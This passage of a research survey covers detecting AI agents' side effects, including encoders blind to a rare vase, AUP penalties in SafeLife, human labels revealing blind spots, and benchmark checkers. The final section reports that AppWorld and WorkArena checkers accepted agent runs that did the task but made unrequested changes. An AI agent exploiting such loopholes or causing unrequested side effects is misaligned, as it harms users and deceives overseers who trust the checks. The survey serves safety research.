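| Push block | 64 | not tested | 27% | 57% |

The division clearly helps when there is a lot to ignore. Oddly, CF-JEPA pushed the block more successfully with two rectangles than with none. The researchers suspect that the spreading loss forces the exogenous part to hold something, so useful information ends up there when the scene has no exogenous changes. A follow-up measurement supports this. The controllable part predicted the block's position and angle less well after training without rectangles than with them.

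A side-effect detector has to track objects like the block, which moves in most of the recordings. A vase that seldom moves could more easily end up in the exogenous part of the representation. CF-JEPA predicts actions only from successive frames, and the robot's own position after one step is often enough to identify the action, so the controllable part may not need to encode the vase. The exogenous part can encode the vase without a penalty while the vase stands still, because a motionless object carries no information about the agent's actions. A detector that used only the controllable part would then miss the vase breaking.

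*CausalDreamer* is the only one of these recent systems with a place specifically for the bird, because one of the four groups in its code is for information that is controllable but irrelevant to reward. The groups sit between a video encoder, whose training is finished, and a pretrained world model, which the researchers train further on the code. On ten familiar tasks, the system averaged 0.199 and the original model 0.175, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. A control model that received the same extra training without the four groups scored 0.167, but the researchers ran it on only half as many episodes. The four groups may therefore help with planning, but the gain is small and appeared on only six of the ten tasks, and the paper reports no significance tests.

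A visible vase probably survives somewhere in this code, because the four groups together have to reconstruct the video encoder's output. But it may not end up in the right group, since all four groups receive the whole frame and no loss keeps the effects of actions out of the two groups for exogenous information. According to the paper, its evaluation did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effect of the action. Those groups also receive the action directly, so they can record the command without recording its effect. If the bird's group changes when the robot moves forward, the change may show only that the robot moved, not that anything broke.

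## Does it help to detect side effects outside the agent's own representation?

Even an encoder trained to keep what the agent controls can miss a vase that breaks only once. A designer can leave the policy's encoder unchanged and detect the damage outside it. If the policy's codes leave out the vase, a penalty computed from them will miss the break, but a penalty computed from a separate encoder or from the true state can register it. People can also inspect the room afterwards and label the outcome. The policy still needs some way to act on what is found.

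### A separate encoder in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, ran the main experiment with a separate encoder. They used attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue auxiliary goals. In the gridworlds of 2019, rewards drawn at random for each state could serve as those goals. SafeLife has billions of states, and learning the returns for such rewards would take far too much data. The researchers therefore took the auxiliary goal from an encoder:

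1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, while the program stores the game screens, shrunk and converted to grey.
2. An autoencoder learns to compress each screen into a single number and to redraw the screen from it. The task reward plays no part.
3. That number becomes the auxiliary reward. For a million steps, a network learns how much of it the agent could collect after each action.
4. The agent trains on the task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, whose weight rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

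In three of the four tasks, the agent builds patterns in the blue goal areas. One of these is an easy version, one has more green cells, and one has spawners that produce yellow cells at random. In the fourth task, the agent removes red cells. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
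|---|---|---|
| Build, easy | 28% | higher |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |

A simpler method, which penalized agents for every cell that differed from the starting board, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without spawners, but its agents earned less reward in all three. When there were spawners, its agents wandered and usually earned no reward.

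To find out whether the autoencoder mattered, Turner and colleagues replaced it with a random projection, a sum of the shrunken screen's pixels with random weights. This removed none of PPO's side effects on the red-cell task and did slightly worse than AUP on the boards with more green cells. With spawners, it matched AUP's reward and removed 48% of PPO's side effects. (One sentence of the paper says that it did extremely poorly there, but the figures that follow and the discussion contradict this.)

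Codes with more numbers mostly led to more side effects, apparently because the resulting rewards were harder to learn. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards also did worse than using one. In a second set of runs on the easy task, the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. The main experiment tested each agent on the eight boards it had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with more boards.

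The auxiliary reward came from a separate encoder, but the rest of the agent learned from SafeLife's internal state, so the policy had access to the green cells whose destruction could raise its penalty. Neither the random projection nor the autoencoder was trained on the task, so comparing them doesn't show whether independence from the task reward helped. A direct test would add an agent whose auxiliary reward came from an encoder trained on the task.

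Why would a single number protect green cells at all? Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder at once, so almost any goal registers the loss. They also prove a limit for changes that the agent can reverse. If it can get from one state to another and back, in at most $k$ steps each way, then its best return on any reward between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

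$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With their discount factor of 0.97, a change that takes three steps to undo can alter the return by at most 2.9, out of a possible 33.3. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an irreversible change will alter the return by more, because that depends on the auxiliary reward.

Live cells in SafeLife affect their neighbours, so losing a pattern can change what the agent is able to build. A vase in a corner affects nothing else, so an auxiliary reward reflects its loss only if the encoder represents the vase. Nothing in an autoencoder's training specifically favours this. Suppose a television covers 6,000 pixels that brighten and dim together with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a vase covers 100 pixels that change by 0.5 when it breaks, and the vase is broken in half of the images. The television contributes a total variance of 60 and the vase 6.25. A linear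 autoencoder with a one-number code keeps the pattern with the most variance, so it would encode the television rather than the vase.

### Penalizing a policy that cannot see the vase

Suppose the detector works perfectly, but the policy's codes still leave out the vase. In the vase room, the short route earned 0.9, the detour earned 0.729, and breaking the vase cost 0.5. Now let the vase stand on the short route in only a fraction $p$ of rooms. A policy that could see it would take the detour in those rooms and the short route in the others. A policy whose code records only the robot's cell has to choose one route for all rooms:

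$$\text{short route: } 0.9 - 0.5\,p, \qquad \text{detour: } 0.729.$$

The robot takes the short route whenever $p$ is below 0.342. If a fifth of the rooms have a vase, the short route averages 0.8, so the robot takes it and breaks every vase it meets. If half of them do, the short route averages 0.65, so the robot always takes the detour, even in rooms without a vase. The penalty can teach the robot to avoid a place, but not to avoid it only when a vase is there.

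If the vase is equally likely to stand on either route, neither route is safe. The robot takes the short one and breaks the vase in half of the rooms. Raising the penalty doesn't change this until the penalty exceeds 1.8, and then the robot does best by not moving. A robot that could see the vase would never break it and would earn 0.81 on average.

Better training doesn't remove this limit. In an asymmetric actor-critic algorithm, the critic, which estimates returns during training, sees the true state, while the policy sees only its codes. Robust Predictable Control is trained in a similar way. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) analyses a version with linear critics. When the critic works from the codes, the upper bound on its error includes a term for aliasing, which occurs when a code merges different situations.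 That term disappears when the critic sees the true state.

In the vase room, such a critic correctly values the short route at 0.4 with a vase and 0.9 without. The policy has the same code in both rooms, so it can respond only to the average. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore compare their policy with the best one that uses the same codes, not with one that can detect the vase. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that the critic can use any signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy's training, so a sensor on the vase could replace the full state. The sensor would help the robot learn faster which route is better on average.

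A simulated robot with an obstructed camera behaved much as this reasoning predicts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained robots to reach goals from camera images while keeping the penalty for running into hazards under a set limit. In one task, the robot had to push a box that blocked its view. It stayed under the limit but hardly improved at the task, whereas agents with other sensors earned much more reward. The researchers attribute the robot's poor performance to the blocked view.

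### When the penalty changes the encoder

The policy stays blind to the vase only if the encoder doesn't change. In Deep Bisimulation for Control, for example, the network that estimates returns also trains the encoder. If the penalty is part of the reward, that network can't predict returns accurately unless the encoder's output includes information about the vase, so its errors push the encoder to keep that information.

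Adding the penalty to the reward also changes the target of a bisimulation loss. If the penalty is 0.5, stepping forward earns 0.5 less when there is a vase ahead. The ordinary metric considers every action, so it puts the rooms with and without the vase at least 0.5 apart, if we ignore the factor $1-c$. The vase is now relevant to reward, so an exact encoder keeps information about it as long as some action could still break it.

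An on-policy metric can fail to make this correction. A blind policy that already takes the detour in every room never incurs the penalty, so the on-policy distance between rooms with and without a vase is zero. Occasional exploration, or steps stored before the policy learned the detour, could still supply the missing difference.

A penalty computed from codes that leave out the vase can't start this process. Something else must already detect the damage.

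In the work of Hogewind and colleagues, the simulator detects when the robot violates a safety rule and reports a cost. The world model learns to predict that cost along with the next image and the reward, which is meant to "include a notion of safety in the latent state". The robots learned to stay within the cost budget on nearly all of the six tasks. The study doesn't isolate the effect of predicting costs, and because the model also learns to reconstruct the image, its latent state might have represented the hazards even without cost prediction. The model's estimates of future cost were too biased to set the weight of the penalty, so the researchers adjusted the weight using the actual cost of each episode. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving model in a similar way, with predictors for cost and safety as well as reward.

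An encoder can't keep information that its sensors don't record, even with extra training signals. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter, which overrides the robot when it predicts danger, had to lift the pan in time. An infrared camera supplied the labels for overheating. The filter succeeded in all 20 trials when it used codes from both an ordinary and an infrared camera. With codes from the ordinary camera alone, it failed in 85% of trials, although its training had included the same labels.

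Accuracy alone would have hidden most of this problem. A simple classifier using the encoded ordinary images was right about overheating 87% of the time, but most moments were safe, so always guessing "safe" would also have been right most of the time. Those codes carried only an estimated 22% of the information needed to determine the label, compared with 80% for infrared. Adding infrared images as supervision during training made the camera-only robot safer, but also more cautious.

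Their second task tests whether the model can predict damage as well as detect it. The robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. From camera images, the codes identified a spill almost perfectly once it had happened. But for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the model had put the probability of one below 20%. When a touch sensor on the robot's finger was added, the model made this mistake only once in 50 trials. A detector that responds only to spilled rice can be used to penalize the robot, but to avoid the spill, the policy needs information about whether the bottle contains rice before the robot tilts it.

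### What labels from people add

People can object to damage that nobody wrote a detector for. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) examines how an agent receives such feedback when its representation is incomplete. In the paper's example, a driving agent trained in a simulator without ambulances can't distinguish real-road situations with an ambulance from those without one. When a person labels the same action acceptable in one case and unacceptable in the other, the agent receives what appear to be contradictory labels for a single state.

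A frozen encoder has the same effect on labels about the vase. Suppose the robot walks through a cell that contains a vase in one room out of ten, and people object every time it breaks one. A model that predicts the labels from the codes can at best predict a 10% chance of an objection, whether or not there is a vase. A penalty based on this prediction is the same in every room, so it makes the robot avoid the cell even when there is no vase in it. If the labels also train the encoder, the conflicting labels push it to encode the two cases differently, provided the camera shows the difference.

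With a frozen encoder, the contradiction can still serve as a warning. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a blind spot as a state in the agent's representation where its chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that the state covers. If the labels are reliable, one objection is enough to identify a blind spot, and no number of approvals can rule one out. A majority vote would discard the objections whenever approvals outnumber them. Rare damage also takes many labels to find. If one visit in a hundred ends in a broken vase, people have to label about 300 visits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break.

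Careless labelling can produce the same pattern. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) examines robots that learn what people want from their corrections. When none of a robot's hypotheses explains the corrections well, its low confidence can reveal that a hypothesis is missing, but the robot may mistake this for slight noise. Showing each recording to several people is one way to tell noisy labels from a flawed encoder. If people disagree about a recording, the labels are noisy. If they agree about every recording, but recordings with the same code get different labels, the encoder has merged states that people care about.

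Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the warning to decide when the agent should ask for help, since an agent that can't tell two situations apart can't learn the right action for both. They tested this with a simulated adviser in a version of Flappy Bird. Flying high was right near steel pipes but lost 100 points near copper ones, and the agent couldn't see the material. With training labels from an adviser who interrupted only dangerous mistakes, the agent asked for help 14% of the time and scored −125, compared with −316 for never asking and 13 for always asking.

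Labels collected while the adviser demonstrated good play made performance worse, at −373. A careful demonstrator seldom visits the states where the agent goes wrong, so few labels cover them. The method also assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. An agent that can't recognise an ambulance may still notice an unusually large vehicle, but a code that records only the robot's cell provides no such clue about the vase.

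Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high side-effect penalty as a cue to ask the designer for feedback. If the penalty were computed from codes that leave out the vase, breaking the vase would not trigger that request.

### Checkers that overlook changes

A detector outside the agent can also miss side effects. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, audited the automatic checkers of two benchmarks for software agents. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses business software in a browser. Abrich edited correct runs by hand, either spoiling the requested work or adding an unrequested change, and confirmed the result in the stored data. The checkers accepted none of the runs with confirmed errors in the requested work, but they accepted some that did the work and also changed something else. The edits targeted weaknesses that Abrich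 had looked for in the checkers' code, so the results don't show how often agents make such changes.

In these cases, the records contained the change, but the checker didn't test for it or had lost the evidence before it returned a verdict. Researchers also use such verdicts as training rewards, which would not discourage the extra change. In Abrich's tests, repaired checkers caught the planted changes. Abrich also proposes comparing the whole final state with the expected one, which would require the checker to ignore legitimate differences such as timestamps and to allow for tasks with several correct outcomes.
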